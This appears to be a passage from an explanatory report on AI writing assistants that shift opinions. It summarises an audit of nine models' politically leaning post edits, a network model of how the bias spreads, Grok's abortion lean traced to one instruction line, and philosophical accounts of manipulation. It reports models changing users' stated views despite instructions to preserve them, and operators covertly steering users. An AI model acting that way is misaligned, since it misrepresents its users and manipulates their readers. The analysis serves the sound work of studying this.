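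Her attitude may also have changed by the time she approves the text. The experiments with biased completions suggest that seeing an argument in her own draft could bring her closer to it. If she comes to agree with it fully, the paragraph expresses her view accurately when she sends it, but only because the assistant changed her mind. A study that measured her opinion only afterwards would find no misrepresentation. Röttger's team avoided this problem by asking writers to rate their agreement before they saw the model's paragraph.

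Academic peer review gives some reason to doubt that people check assisted text more carefully when more is at stake than a payment for taking part in a study. A detection tool classified 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, as AI-generated, although the conference banned such reviews and senior colleagues could see each reviewer's name. Abdulhai and colleagues compared about 9,000 of these with human reviews of the same papers. The AI-generated reviews gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 against 4.13, and commented less on clarity and more on whether other researchers could reproduce the results. Reviewers who delegate the work may differ from those who don't, so this comparison doesn't show what they would have concluded themselves. But the researchers who submitted papers, and the people deciding which to accept, had asked for a named expert's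 judgement, and they couldn't tell from the expert's approval of the text whether they had received it.

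## How small edits could shift opinion across a social network

When an assistant changes the opinion in one person's post, it misleads that person's readers. On a social network those readers write posts too, so if the same assistant edits many people's posts in the same direction, the change could reach people who have never used it. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models consistently push opinions in one direction when they edit posts, then built a mathematical model of how this bias might spread. They also traced the bias of a tool on X, formerly Twitter, to one line of its instructions. The evidence that language models have such biases is fairly good, but the evidence that this would move public opinion comes entirely from the mathematical model, which depends on assumptions about how people influence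 one another.

### Nine models and 13 topics

The researchers imitated social networks' tools for polishing posts. In one task, nine language models improved real Twitter posts on six topics, including feminism and Donald Trump. In the other, they turned single-sentence arguments into posts on eight topics, including gun control and the death penalty. Abortion was in both sets, so there were 13 topics in all. The researchers used the system prompt to tell the models to keep "the user's voice and meaning", and made ordinary requests such as "Improve the following post" or "Make the following post more engaging". Eight were fairly small models whose weights anyone can download, from Google, Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and OpenAI. The ninth was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

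To measure expressed opinion, the researchers gave every text a score from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). They built five classifiers for each topic, each of which turns a text into an embedding and compares it with two reference points: the average embedding of human texts in favour and the average of those against. If $s_+$ and $s_-$ are the text's similarities to the two, the classifier's score is

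$$x = \frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau} + e^{s_-/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that controls how sharply the score responds to a difference between the similarities. The final score is an average of the five, with more weight on the more accurate classifiers. On texts that people had written, this method picked the correct side for 87% of the Twitter posts and 90% of the arguments.

The score measures the classifiers' confidence that a text is in favour, not how strongly the writer feels. One feminist's sarcastic post, which said that wanting a better world apparently "makes me ugly", scored 0.704. A version by Meta's Llama, in which she was proud to be "a vocal advocate for equality", scored 0.965. The second is more explicit, but it doesn't necessarily express a stronger opinion.

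If the models had only made posts clearer, favourable posts would have moved towards 1 and unfavourable ones towards 0, and the changes would have roughly cancelled out. The researchers therefore subtracted each post's original score from its edited score and averaged the differences over a balanced sample, with up to 200 posts from each side. An average well above or below zero means the model treated the two sides differently.

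The averages were often well away from zero, and models from different companies tended to lean the same way. They leaned towards gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and against atheism and the death penalty, according to a summary by Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026), *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*. Because of this similarity, the leans of competing assistants wouldn't cancel out across a social network.

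### Posts that changed sides

The researchers left out of the main averages every edited post that ended up on the opposite side from the original, assuming few people would publish one, and counted those reversals separately. The table gives the reversal rates for GPT-5.6 Luna and Google's Gemma 3 12B.

| Topic | Gemma: for to against | Gemma: against to for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for to against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against to for |
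|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4% | 60.8% | 0.9% | 18.8% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 6.4% | 56.7% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Gun control | 0.2% | 31.6% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Death penalty | 21.8% | 0.3% | 11.2% | 1.6% |
| Atheism | 19.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Donald Trump | 7.9% | 7.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |

GPT-5.6 Luna reversed far fewer posts than Gemma on most topics, but on feminism, gun control and the death penalty its reversals favored the same side as Gemma's. When asked to turn an argument for the death penalty into a post, it wrote one that the classifiers read as opposing the death penalty about one time in nine, while it turned arguments against the death penalty into posts read as supporting it less than one time in 60.

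In some reversals, the model seems to have misinterpreted sarcasm. A climate sceptic mocked news of "ice cracking in the summer" and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Mistral's model rewrote the post as an earnest warning about thinning Arctic ice, with the hashtag #ClimateAction. A writer who read that version would presumably reject it. The milder edits, which keep her on the same side of the issue, are more likely to reach her followers.

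These rates probably overstate how often the meaning changed. The researchers kept only originals that the classifiers had placed on the correct side, but didn't filter the edited posts this way. The classifiers' mistakes would therefore produce some apparent reversals even if the meaning never changed. Random mistakes can't easily explain a rate of 61% in one direction and 0.4% in the other, but a systematic mistake could, if the classifiers label polished writing on feminism as favourable whatever it argues.

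The researchers checked whether the scores reflected real changes by telling Gemma to support views ranging in seven steps from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. As expected, its edits became more favorable to Hillary Clinton and less favorable to Trump as the instructions became more liberal. This suggests that the classifiers can detect changes in stance, but the check could not reveal a constant error, because it would affect all seven steps equally. Having people rate a sample of the posts would show whether there is such an error, and Tsirtsis and colleagues propose involving human participants in later work.

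### Politics or politeness

Among the posts that stayed on the same side, Gemma's edits favoured both Clinton and Trump and pushed against atheism, so a left-wing bias doesn't explain all of the results.

A tendency toward friendly, upbeat text could explain much of the pattern. Posts against feminism or a politician are often insults, and making an insult more courteous can easily turn it into praise. One person asked whether the country was "so desperate" that it would consider a woman over 60 as president, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B rewrote this as a tribute to experience and resilience. Many of the atheists' posts attacked Christianity, so softening them made them more respectful of religion. In Gemma's version of a post saying that Jesus wasn't real, his story "continues to inspire". If this explanation is right, a request to make posts nicer can be enough to produce a political lean against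 whichever side tends to express itself more angrily.

The researchers also asked the models to write their own statements on each topic and scored those. Across combinations of model and topic, the correlation between a model's stated opinion and the lean of its edits was 0.41, so stated opinion accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in the edits (0.41² ≈ 0.17). On atheism, the models' own statements were favourable but their edits leaned the other way. A company that checked its assistant by asking for its opinion of atheism would therefore be misled about how it edits atheists' posts.

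### A model of opinions on a network

To work out what a consistent lean might do to a whole network, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a model that the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Each person starts with an innate opinion between 0 and 1. In every round, she forms a new opinion by averaging her innate one with the opinions that the people she follows appear to hold:

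$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda_i\, x_i(0) + (1-\lambda_i)\sum_j W_{ij}\, y_j(t)$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is person $i$'s opinion in round $t$, and $x_i(0)$ is her innate opinion. Her stubbornness, $\lambda_i$, is the weight she gives to that innate opinion. The weight $W_{ij}$ is how much she listens to each other person $j$, and these weights add up to 1. In the original model, she perceives each person's opinion $x_j(t)$ accurately. In the new one, an AI edits each post before she sees it, so she perceives $y_j(t) = f(x_j(t))$ instead.

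The simplest version of the edit is a weighted average of the writer's opinion and a fixed point:

$$f(x) = m\,x + (1-m)\,\nu$$

The fixed point $\nu$ is the AI's neutral point, the opinion it leaves unchanged. It pulls other opinions towards $\nu$ with strength $1-m$. If $\nu$ is 0.8 and the strength is 0.1, the AI shifts a post's opinion from 0.3 to 0.35. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare such an AI to an "invisible neighbor" whose opinion never changes and to whom everyone on the network partly listens.

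An AI with a neutral point in the middle of the scale would favour neither side in principle, but it could still do harm by changing the balance of opinion. If most people oppose a policy and the average opinion is 0.3, an assistant with $\nu = 0.5$ pulls everyone's posts towards the minority.

The effect on the average opinion has a simple formula if everyone is equally stubborn and influence is balanced, meaning that everyone has the same total influence on others. This is the case, for example, if friends always influence each other equally. The average of what people perceive is then the average of all the edited posts, so

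$$\bar{x}(t+1) = \lambda\,\bar{x}(0) + (1-\lambda)\left[m\,\bar{x}(t) + (1-m)\,\nu\right]$$

Opinions eventually stop changing, at which point $\bar{x}(t+1)$ and $\bar{x}(t)$ have the same value, $\bar{x}$. Solving for $\bar{x}$ and subtracting the starting average gives

$$\bar{x} - \bar{x}(0) = \underbrace{\frac{1-\lambda}{1-m(1-\lambda)}}_{\text{amplification}} \times \underbrace{(1-m)\left(\nu-\bar{x}(0)\right)}_{\text{one-off bias}}$$

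The one-off bias is how far a single round of editing would move the average post if people didn't influence each other. The amplification factor is how much the network multiplies that bias. Without the AI, $m$ is 1, the one-off bias is zero, and the average never moves.

### An example that crosses the midpoint

Suppose that people's average opinion on some proposal is 0.45, slightly against. Everyone gives 30% of the weight to her innate opinion ($\lambda = 0.3$), and the AI pulls every post a tenth of the way ($m = 0.9$) towards a neutral point of 0.8. The one-off bias is then $0.1 \times (0.8 - 0.45) = 0.035$, a change that few people would notice in a single post. The amplification factor is

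$$\frac{0.7}{1 - 0.9 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.7}{0.37} \approx 1.89$$

so the average rises by about 0.066, to 0.516. The network has moved from slightly against to slightly in favour.

The extra movement comes from repeated rounds of editing. In the first round, people see posts that are 0.035 more favourable than their writers intended, and their opinions shift by 70% of that difference, which raises the average to 0.4745. In the second, they write from these new opinions, and the AI edits the posts again. Each round adds 63% as much as the one before, so the average reaches 0.490 in the second round and just under 0.500 in the third, then passes the midpoint in the fourth.

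An average can cross the midpoint without most people doing so. For example, a starting average of 0.45 could come from 60% of people starting at around 0.25 and 40% at around 0.75. If everyone listened equally to everyone else, the first group would end up at about 0.39 without the AI and 0.46 with it, still against the proposal. If innate opinions also varied within each group, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the share in favour would rise from about 36% to 44%, which is a large change but not enough to win a vote.

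The result depends heavily on how stubborn people are. The table keeps everything else in the example the same.

| Stubbornness ($\lambda$) | Amplification | Final average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.74 | 0.616 |
| 0.3 | 1.89 | 0.516 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.482 |
| 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.464 |

The network amplifies the bias only when $m(1-\lambda)$ is greater than $\lambda$. If people give at least half the weight to their innate opinions, this can never happen, and the network weakens the bias. So the claim that social networks magnify small edits holds only if people are fairly easily swayed by those they follow.

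### Simulations on real networks

Real networks aren't balanced and real edits aren't linear, so the researchers ran simulations on actual connections from Facebook, Google Plus and Twitter. The Twitter data covered 81,306 users and about 1.8 million follower links. The researchers invented the users' opinions, with one group starting around 0.25 and the other around 0.75.

The researchers estimated the AI's effect from Gemma's edits in the audit. To predict a post's score after editing, they took a weighted average of the edited scores of audit posts with similar original scores, using a separate curve for each topic. They then made a fixed share of users adopters, who passed every post through the AI, and ran each simulation for 100 rounds.

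On abortion, 40% of users started in favour. The average opinion stayed against when nobody used the AI and became more favourable as more users adopted it. Across topics, the more strongly Gemma's edits leaned towards one side, the further the average moved in that direction. The shift was largest when users were easily influenced, opinion was almost evenly split, and the AI's edits favoured the minority view.

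With 60% of users as adopters, the largest shift across many combinations of settings was 9.2 times the one-off bias. In the balanced formula, amplification can't exceed $(1-\lambda)/\lambda$, so a factor of 9.2 would require people to give at least nine-tenths of the weight to what others appear to think. The simulated networks don't have to obey that limit, but it gives an idea of how suggestible people might have to be. The ratio can also be large because the one-off bias is tiny, in which case even 9.2 times as much may not be a big change.

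The researchers relaxed two assumptions. When users became less likely to use the AI as their opinions grew stronger, the average opinion moved further in the AI's direction. When users instead became less stubborn if the people they followed disagreed with them, it moved less far. Both results are surprising because, at least in the balanced formula, less editing should weaken the AI's pull and less stubbornness should strengthen it. They suggest that the shape of the estimated curves or of the network can matter as much as the quantities in the formula.

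### How many people use these tools

The size of the shift also depends on how many people use the AI. In the worked example, everyone's posts go through it. If only a random 60% of people used it, and everyone listened equally to everyone else, the final average would be 0.493 instead of 0.516, just short of the midpoint. At 10%, it would be 0.458, hardly different from the start.

Sixty per cent is high compared with the available estimates. The AI-detection company Pangram analysed about a million posts that users of its browser extension had seen and agreed to share. It classified 10% of those on X and more than 40% of long posts on LinkedIn as AI-generated, according to *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* (Spero, 2026). The data come from people who cared enough about AI writing to install a detector, and exclude posts under 50 words, which means most ordinary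 posts on X. Fully generated posts also differ from edited ones, so these figures are only a rough guide.

Much of that text probably came from general chatbots. LinkedIn's chief executive said in June 2025 that few members used the company's own polishing tool (Shibu, 2025). LinkedIn removed the tool in July 2026 and replaced it with a proofreader that is supposed to leave the writer's voice alone (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In the model, a proofreader that works as promised has an $m$ close to 1. The audit imitated a polishing tool with prompts that the researchers wrote themselves, so it doesn't show how LinkedIn's tool handled the opinions people expressed.

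### One line in Grok's instructions

The remaining experiment concerns a tool for readers. On X, anyone can press "Explain this post" to get background from Grok on someone else's post. This leaves the writer's words unchanged but may affect how a reader understands them.

X had published the feature's instructions, so the researchers could run them on Grok themselves. They took 78 2016 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life, and asked Grok five times for three explanatory claims about each post. GPT-5.4 then classified the 1,170 claims as pro-choice, pro-life or neutral.

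When a post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported it and 10% opposed it. When a post was pro-life, more than half supported it and 4% opposed it. The researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one (95% credible interval 9 to 38), and 4 points more likely to oppose a pro-choice post than a pro-life one (1 to 8).

A gap like this might arise without bias if the pro-life posts happened to mention more things for which Grok could find supporting evidence. To test this, the researchers removed each of X's four guidelines in turn and ran the same posts again. One guideline was to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary" ("based" is internet slang for boldly indifferent to what others think). Including this line increased the gap in support by 20 points (11 to 28) and the gap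 in opposition by 5 points (2 to 8). Without it, neither gap was distinguishable from zero, and no other guideline significantly increased both gaps.

Because the posts and the model stayed the same, this is good evidence that the line caused most of the lean. The line doesn't mention abortion, and it tells Grok to "remain objective". Grok may have treated the pro-choice position as the mainstream narrative it was supposed to challenge. Whoever wrote the line may not have been thinking about abortion, and someone checking it for political bias could easily have approved it.

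X's users may have been getting different instructions from the published ones. In July 2025, xAI, the company that makes Grok, blamed some of the chatbot's antisemitic posts partly on a line about not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line had never appeared in xAI's published prompts. The audit also covered only one topic, used ten-year-old posts, and relied on a language model to judge all the claims.

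These results can't be fed directly into the network model either. The model would treat Grok's explanation as replacing the opinion in the post, whereas a reader has to ask for the explanation, sees both, and can tell them apart. But a single change to the instructions can affect every explanation X produces afterwards, which no individual user could do by persuading her followers.

### Assumptions that nobody has tested on people

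In the network model, each person's opinion moves towards the average of the opinions they see. Researchers have tested the original version, by Friedkin and Johnsen, against real behaviour, including discussions in small groups and book clubs, and it did well enough to become a standard tool. But book club members have agreed to listen to one another, whereas people scrolling past strangers' posts may ignore most of them, or become more hostile to a view the more often they see it. Other models allow for some of this by letting people respond only to views close to their own. An AI that made opposing posts seem more moderate could have a larger effect in such a model, because more people would respond to them.

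The closest measurement in people comes from the study by Röttger and colleagues, in which AI-assisted paragraphs were slightly more persuasive than unassisted ones. The study measured the effect of one paragraph on people who were paid to read it. It doesn't show whether those readers would then write slightly different posts of their own, which is how the effect builds up in the model.

The simulated adopters also use the AI for every post and publish whatever it returns. Publishing its text unchanged is fairly realistic, since writers in the same study seldom edited the assistant's paragraph. Using it for every post is less realistic, because people who feel strongly enough about abortion to post about it may want to use their own words, and they write many of the posts that others see.

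The model also assumes that users respond to other people's edited posts but not to their own, which could make its estimate of the effect too low. In the experiments by Jakesch and Williams-Ceci, writing with a biased assistant changed the writers' own attitudes, so a real person using one might move towards the AI's position before any of their followers read the post.

Tsirtsis and colleagues say that measuring these effects requires a large study on a real platform. A company could run one by giving an editing tool to some groups of connected users several weeks before others, much as Change.org did with whole countries, and surveying both the users and their followers. If the opinions of followers who had never used the tool also shifted, that would be the first direct evidence that the bias spreads.

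## Whether a biased suggestion is manipulation

A biased completion may favour one side because of an oversight, a secret instruction or a paid campaign. Whether it manipulates the writer depends partly on the cause, but the main philosophical accounts of manipulation disagree about which causes matter.

### Four versions of one completion

In every version, the assistant completes "In my view" with the Eighth Amendment argument against the death penalty. The writer accepts the sentence, and her opinion moves slightly towards it.

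In the accidental version, the model's training data contains more arguments against the death penalty than for it, and nobody at the company notices. In the ordered version, the operator writes a secret system prompt telling the assistant to oppose the death penalty. In the paid version, a campaign group pays the operator to favour its side, and nobody tells the users. In the disclosed version, the operator writes the same system prompt as in the ordered version but puts a notice beside the text box saying that the assistant argues against the death penalty.

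The paid version is hypothetical, but researchers have discussed similar arrangements. Chaudhary and Penn (2024), in *Large Language Models as Instruments of Power*, suggest that companies could connect language models to automated online advertising auctions, so that promotional content appears when a user mentions certain words. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, raise the possibility that companies could fund models through advertising and sell control over the models' biases to the highest bidder.

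### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. An influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily notice it by trying to work out what was affecting her. The weaknesses can be common to most people, such as a tendency to follow the crowd, or specific to one person, such as a teenager's insecurity on a particular evening.

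A biased completion may be manipulation even though the writer can read every word of it, because she can't see why it takes the side it does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Radim Belohrad thinks a hidden intention is enough to make an influence manipulative, even if the influence itself is obvious. Someone who doesn't know what an influence is for may not stop to consider whether to resist it.

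The version in which the operator orders the bias fits this account fairly well. The operator intends to influence the writer, and she couldn't discover the instruction by thinking harder about her essay. The suggestion also arrives when she has paused and may not have settled on a view. Susser and colleagues add that people stop noticing tools they use habitually, which is likely to happen with a feature that appears many times a day.

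Biased suggestions match manipulation less closely on targeting, because everyone receives suggestions for the same side. An assistant that adapted to each writer would be a clearer case. Chaudhary and Penn describe a possible technique they call "mirroring and steering", in which a company trains a model on a user's writing so that its suggestions feel like things she would have said anyway.

The paid version is manipulation for the same reasons as the ordered one. Susser and colleagues compare advertisements disguised as ordinary posts to a Trojan horse, and a paid completion would be even better disguised, because it would appear as the writer's own sentence. The accidental version isn't manipulation, since nobody intended to influence anyone. The disclosed version isn't either, provided the notice actually makes the writer aware of the influence.

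The main objection to this account is that people can manipulate others openly. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* discusses an example from the philosopher Moti Gorin in which an employee wants the same promotion as a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic. He drinks in front of her, offers her alcohol and describes the pleasures of being drunk, making no secret of his aim. She relapses and he gets the job. In an example closer to software, a marketing expert about to turn 30 starts seeing advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why they are appearing and tries to ignore them, but begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

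Susser and colleagues reply that most people who seem to manipulate openly are probably trying to hide what they are doing and failing. Once the target knows about the attempt, she can take it into account when she decides. This reply is plausible for a clumsy guilt trip but less convincing for the employee, who hides nothing and still succeeds.

Klenk also objects that the account makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim is. Suppose a newspaper exposes the operator's secret instruction, and two people then use the assistant, only one of whom has read the story. On a strict reading, the operator manipulates only the person who missed the story, although it has treated them identically. Klenk worries that this way of thinking encourages governments to educate the public instead of regulating the companies responsible.

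A defender can distinguish attempts from successes. The operator tried to influence both people covertly but succeeded with only one. Klenk accepts that defining manipulation as attempted hidden influence would avoid this problem, but he thinks it would weaken other reasons for holding the view. The attempt seems to matter more than the success when judging an operator's conduct.

### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

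The philosopher Robert Noggle originally argued that the manipulator's fault lies in trying to make someone violate what the manipulator considers the norms for beliefs, desires or emotions. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account. Beliefs should be true, for example, and jealousy should have some basis. Iago manipulates Othello by making him jealous even though his wife is faithful.

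This account describes trickery well but fits pressure, such as nagging, less obviously. Noggle tried to cover both with one account in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020). According to Klenk's *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024), the revised account requires an intention to make someone commit some kind of mistake.

Under either formulation, whether the ordered version is manipulation depends on what the operator believes. If its managers think the constitutional argument is wrong, they are manipulating the writer, because they are trying to give her a belief they consider false. If they believe that executions violate the Eighth Amendment, it is not manipulation, because they consider the belief true.

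Sincere managers could still be relying on a different mistake by the writer, who probably takes the completion for a neutral guess at what she was about to say. They may have kept the instruction secret to preserve that belief. It doesn't matter whether the secrecy helps, because Noggle's account concerns what the manipulator is trying to do, just as a fraudster has tried to deceive his victim even if the lie made no difference.

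In the paid version, too, the campaigners may believe every word of the sentence, while the operator expects the writer to mistake an advertisement for a prediction. In the disclosed version, the writer can't make that mistake, so the operator manipulates the writer only if it thinks the argument itself is bad. The accidental version isn't manipulation, because nobody is trying to cause a mistake.

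Klenk's strongest counterexample involves automated testing, in which software compares several designs and adopts whichever performs best. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people accept 20% of an assistant's balanced suggestions and 26% of its one-sided ones. The software would then choose the one-sided kind. The engineer who started the test wanted more people to use the feature and never thought about how the suggestions would affect their beliefs. On Noggle's account, neither she nor the company has manipulated anyone, even if millions end up with badly supported opinions.

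Noggle's defenders could say that she was careless, which is a separate fault with its own remedies, and that if she later learns what the test selected and keeps it, she then intends the result. The first point is reasonable, but the second confuses foreseeing a result with intending it. A surgeon knows that an operation will leave a scar without intending to scar the patient, and an engineer can foresee that users will form bad beliefs while aiming only at a higher acceptance rate. Noggle's account is therefore lenient toward a company that wants something other than the mistakes it causes, as most companies probably do.

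### Influence that doesn't track reasons

Both Noggle and Susser's group look for something wrong with what happens to the target, such as a mistake or a lack of awareness. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) argues that manipulation does not always impair a person's reasoning. In one of his examples, Jacques believes in God, but has concluded after long reflection that without God life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to live. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, presents him with the strongest arguments against God's existence. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself.

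Most people would say that James manipulated his cousin Jacques, although James tells no lies and exploits no bias in how Jacques thinks. If James is an atheist himself, he also doesn't give Jacques a belief that he considers false, so the example is a problem for Noggle's account as well.

Gorin's explanation is that manipulative influence doesn't track reasons. One way to apply this is to ask whether the influencer would have pushed for the same result even if the reasons had been against it. James would have, because he wanted the money and used arguments only as the most effective way to get it.

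This account suits completions because they often contain real arguments. Several Supreme Court justices have held that the death penalty violates the Eighth Amendment, so a writer who accepts the suggestion isn't being irrational. She resembles the religious voters in another of Gorin's examples, in which a candidate who privately doubts that God exists quotes Scripture at rallies. The voters sensibly infer that he shares their values and vote for him, and he depends on that reasoning.

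The paid version is the clearest case of manipulation on this account. The assistant argues against the death penalty because opponents paid, and would argue for it if supporters had offered more, regardless of which side has the stronger arguments.

A bias that managers ordered is harder to judge. Managers who opposed the death penalty after studying the evidence, and would reverse the instruction if they changed their minds, are responding to reasons to some extent. But the influence the writer experiences may not respond to reasons. If the assistant has a second hidden instruction like the one in the 2023 experiment, it keeps arguing for its side however good her objections are.

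The model in the accidental version doesn't track reasons either. It suggests whatever its training data made more probable, which might reflect how often people repeated an argument rather than how good it was. But Gorin is writing about how people influence one another, and in this version nobody has chosen to influence the writer's view of the death penalty.

Disclosure makes no difference to any of this, which leads to a counterexample. A defence lawyer argues for acquittal because the client pays her, and would argue for conviction if she worked for the prosecution. Her influence on the jury doesn't track the reasons for believing the client innocent, but few people think every competent defence lawyer manipulates the jury.

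The natural reply is that the jurors know the lawyer's role and will also hear from the prosecutor. That seems right, but it makes openness relevant again and adds a second condition, that someone presents the other side. An assistant with a notice beside the text box would meet only the first condition, because it shows the writer one completion at a time and no opposing assistant replies.

### Indifference to giving good reasons

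Klenk defines someone as acting manipulatively if he wants another person to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether his method of influencing her will reveal any reasons she may have to do so. He needn't wish her any harm. A parent who gets a toddler into the car with a song, without caring whether the song explains why they have to leave, would be manipulating the child by this definition. Klenk suspects that manipulating young children is often permissible, because he treats manipulation as a type of influence that isn't wrong by definition.

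Klenk suggests detecting indifference in software by comparing what a system produced with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons. An assistant with that aim might have mentioned that the Supreme Court allows executions, or offered one argument from each side. A larger gap between that text and the real suggestion is stronger evidence of indifference. But the test has to allow for length, since a completion of about 24 words will leave out a great deal even if its designers mean well.

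The ordered version is probably manipulative on this account. The operator wants people to oppose the death penalty, and someone who wanted them to understand the issue would be unlikely to secretly instruct the assistant to produce one-sided sentences. The paid version is more clearly manipulative. The disclosed version is also manipulative in most cases, because telling people that an assistant is one-sided doesn't make its suggestions more informative about the death penalty.

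If the bias is accidental, the assistant is not meant to change the writer's opinion on the death penalty, so it doesn't manipulate that opinion. But if the company tuned it to produce whatever people accept, its purpose is to get her to accept suggestions, and the company may not have cared whether they gave her a good reason to. Klenk's account would then imply that the assistant manipulates her into accepting the text, and that the shift in her opinion is a side effect.

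That result points to the account's main weakness, its breadth. Klenk acknowledges a risk that all generative AI would count as manipulative, which would erase the distinction between its legitimate and illegitimate uses. The account may also count some ordinary behaviour as manipulation. Noggle has pointed out that dressing smartly for a job interview is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, yet it hardly looks like manipulation. The possible problem for the account is that the candidate wants to make an impression and usually doesn't care whether her jacket reveals a reason to hire her.

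Klenk can reply that calling the jacket manipulative doesn't mean it's wrong. This is consistent, but it makes his verdicts less useful for judging whether an operator has done something wrong. If singing to toddlers counts as manipulation, then after finding that an assistant manipulates its users, we still have to ask whether that manipulation is wrong.

### How the verdicts compare

The table gives the verdict of each account on whether someone manipulates the writer's opinion of the death penalty.

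| Account | Accidental | Ordered | Paid | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes | No, if the notice makes her aware of the influence |
| Faulty beliefs, desires or emotions (Noggle) | No | Yes, if the operator relies on her making a mistake | Yes, if the operator relies on her making a mistake | Only if the operator thinks the argument is bad |
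| Not tracking reasons (Gorin) | No | Probably | Yes | Probably |
| Indifference to giving reasons (Klenk) | No | Probably | Yes | Probably |

The accounts mostly agree that a biased suggestion is manipulation when it results from a secret order or a secret payment. An operator who ordered the bias could avoid the charge only under fairly unusual conditions, such as sincerely believing the argument and keeping the instruction secret for a reason unrelated to its effect. Even then, the operator would still be manipulating users on Susser and colleagues' account, though not on Noggle's.

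The main disagreement is over disclosure. An honest notice removes the fault in manipulation if that fault is deceiving people or keeping them unaware, but it does little if the fault is disregard for whether someone has good reasons to change her mind. The lawyer example suggests that openness matters, while the example of the employee who openly tempted his colleague suggests that it isn't always enough. A disclosed assistant seems closer to the lawyer, since the writer knows its role and it isn't exploiting an addiction, but the writer would still be better off hearing from the other side.

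### Software that intends nothing

The usual forms of all four accounts require a manipulator with an intention or an aim, and it is doubtful that a language model has either. As Jones and Bergen explain, some researchers think models are causally connected to the world in the right way to have beliefs or intentions, while others think they learn only patterns in the form of language. If the sceptics are right, it might seem that no software could manipulate anyone.

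Jones and Bergen describe two ways around this for the related case of deception. One is to drop the mental terms and say that a system deceives whenever its output leads people to false beliefs. That avoids having to prove what a machine intends, but it puts random errors in the same category as falsehoods that a system produces only when rewarded for them. The other is to define intention by behaviour and training. Jones and Bergen call deception "strategic" if it depends on particular rewards or instructions, so the same system could have told the truth under different ones.

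Their approach suggests a test for writing assistants. Someone with access to the model could remove or reverse its instructions and see whether its suggestions changed sides. They would change in the ordered version but not in the accidental one, because there the lean comes from the training data. A model trained with rewards for accepted suggestions would be an intermediate case. Its lean would survive a new system prompt, but would probably change if the developers rewarded something else.

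The philosopher Jessica Pepp and her co-authors defend a more ambitious response, revising the concept of manipulation so that it no longer requires intention. They explain the difficulty in Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* with the example of Daniel. Another person inadvertently triggers his sudden desire to get drunk and relive the excitement of a former relationship. This influence bypasses Daniel's rational decision-making, but the other person hasn't manipulated him. An account without intention has to exclude cases like Daniel's and still include algorithms that steer their users. Otherwise, Pepp and her co-authors write, people may have to accept that they don't really know what they mean when they say machines manipulate them. They are optimistic that a revised account can succeed, and develop one in *Manipulative Machines*.

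One possible revision requires that the influence exist because of its effect. The person Daniel met had the features that set off his desire for reasons unrelated to their effect on him, so this revision excludes that case. The one-sided suggestions in the testing example survived because people accepted them, so the assistant could be manipulating people into accepting text even though nobody planned it. Klenk similarly says that his account can refer to an influence's function instead of anyone's intention. The function of a video site's prompt to watch another clip is to keep people watching, whatever its designers intended.

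This revised concept of manipulation is useful for describing what software does, but less useful for assigning blame. Some orchids have flowers that resemble female bees because the resemblance attracts males, which spread the pollen. Biologists can reasonably say that the orchid manipulates the bee, but nobody has wronged the bee. If a writing assistant manipulates people only in this sense, that doesn't settle who is responsible.

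When an operator instructs a model to favor one side, whether the suggestion is manipulation doesn't depend on whether the model intended anything. The operator chose the side and wrote the instruction, and the model carried it out. Most of the practical cases that worry people are probably like this, so the question of whether models have intentions can often be set aside.

In the paid version, it is harder to locate the fault in the operator, because the relevant intentions may belong to different parties. Suppose the campaign group's contract requires the operator to label its suggestions as sponsored, but the operator removes the label after finding that people accept more suggestions without it. The group intends to change opinions but not to hide anything, while the operator hides the sponsorship but doesn't care what anyone thinks about executions. Neither has the full intention that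 Susser and colleagues describe. But it would be strange to conclude that nobody manipulated the writer, since the operator knew it was selling influence over her opinions and chose to conceal it.

An accidental bias may also stop being accidental once an outside audit reveals it to the operator, because leaving it in place is then a decision. If the operator keeps the bias because its managers like the favoured side, the case becomes much like one in which the operator ordered it. If the operator does nothing because fixing the bias is expensive, its conduct is better described as negligence than manipulation. An outsider would need the company's records to tell these motives apart.

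### The objection that everything influences people

An operator accused of manipulation might answer that every text influences its readers and every default influences its users. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a version of this argument about doctors, who have to describe an operation by its survival rate or its death rate. Even a doctor who gives both has to give one first. According to the argument, since she can't avoid influencing the patient, she isn't manipulative if she chooses the order deliberately.

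The objection is a good reason to avoid very broad definitions of manipulation. The Encyclopedia points out that if manipulation included every influence except coercion and rational persuasion, and all manipulation were wrong, no other form of influence would ever be legitimate, which few people would accept.

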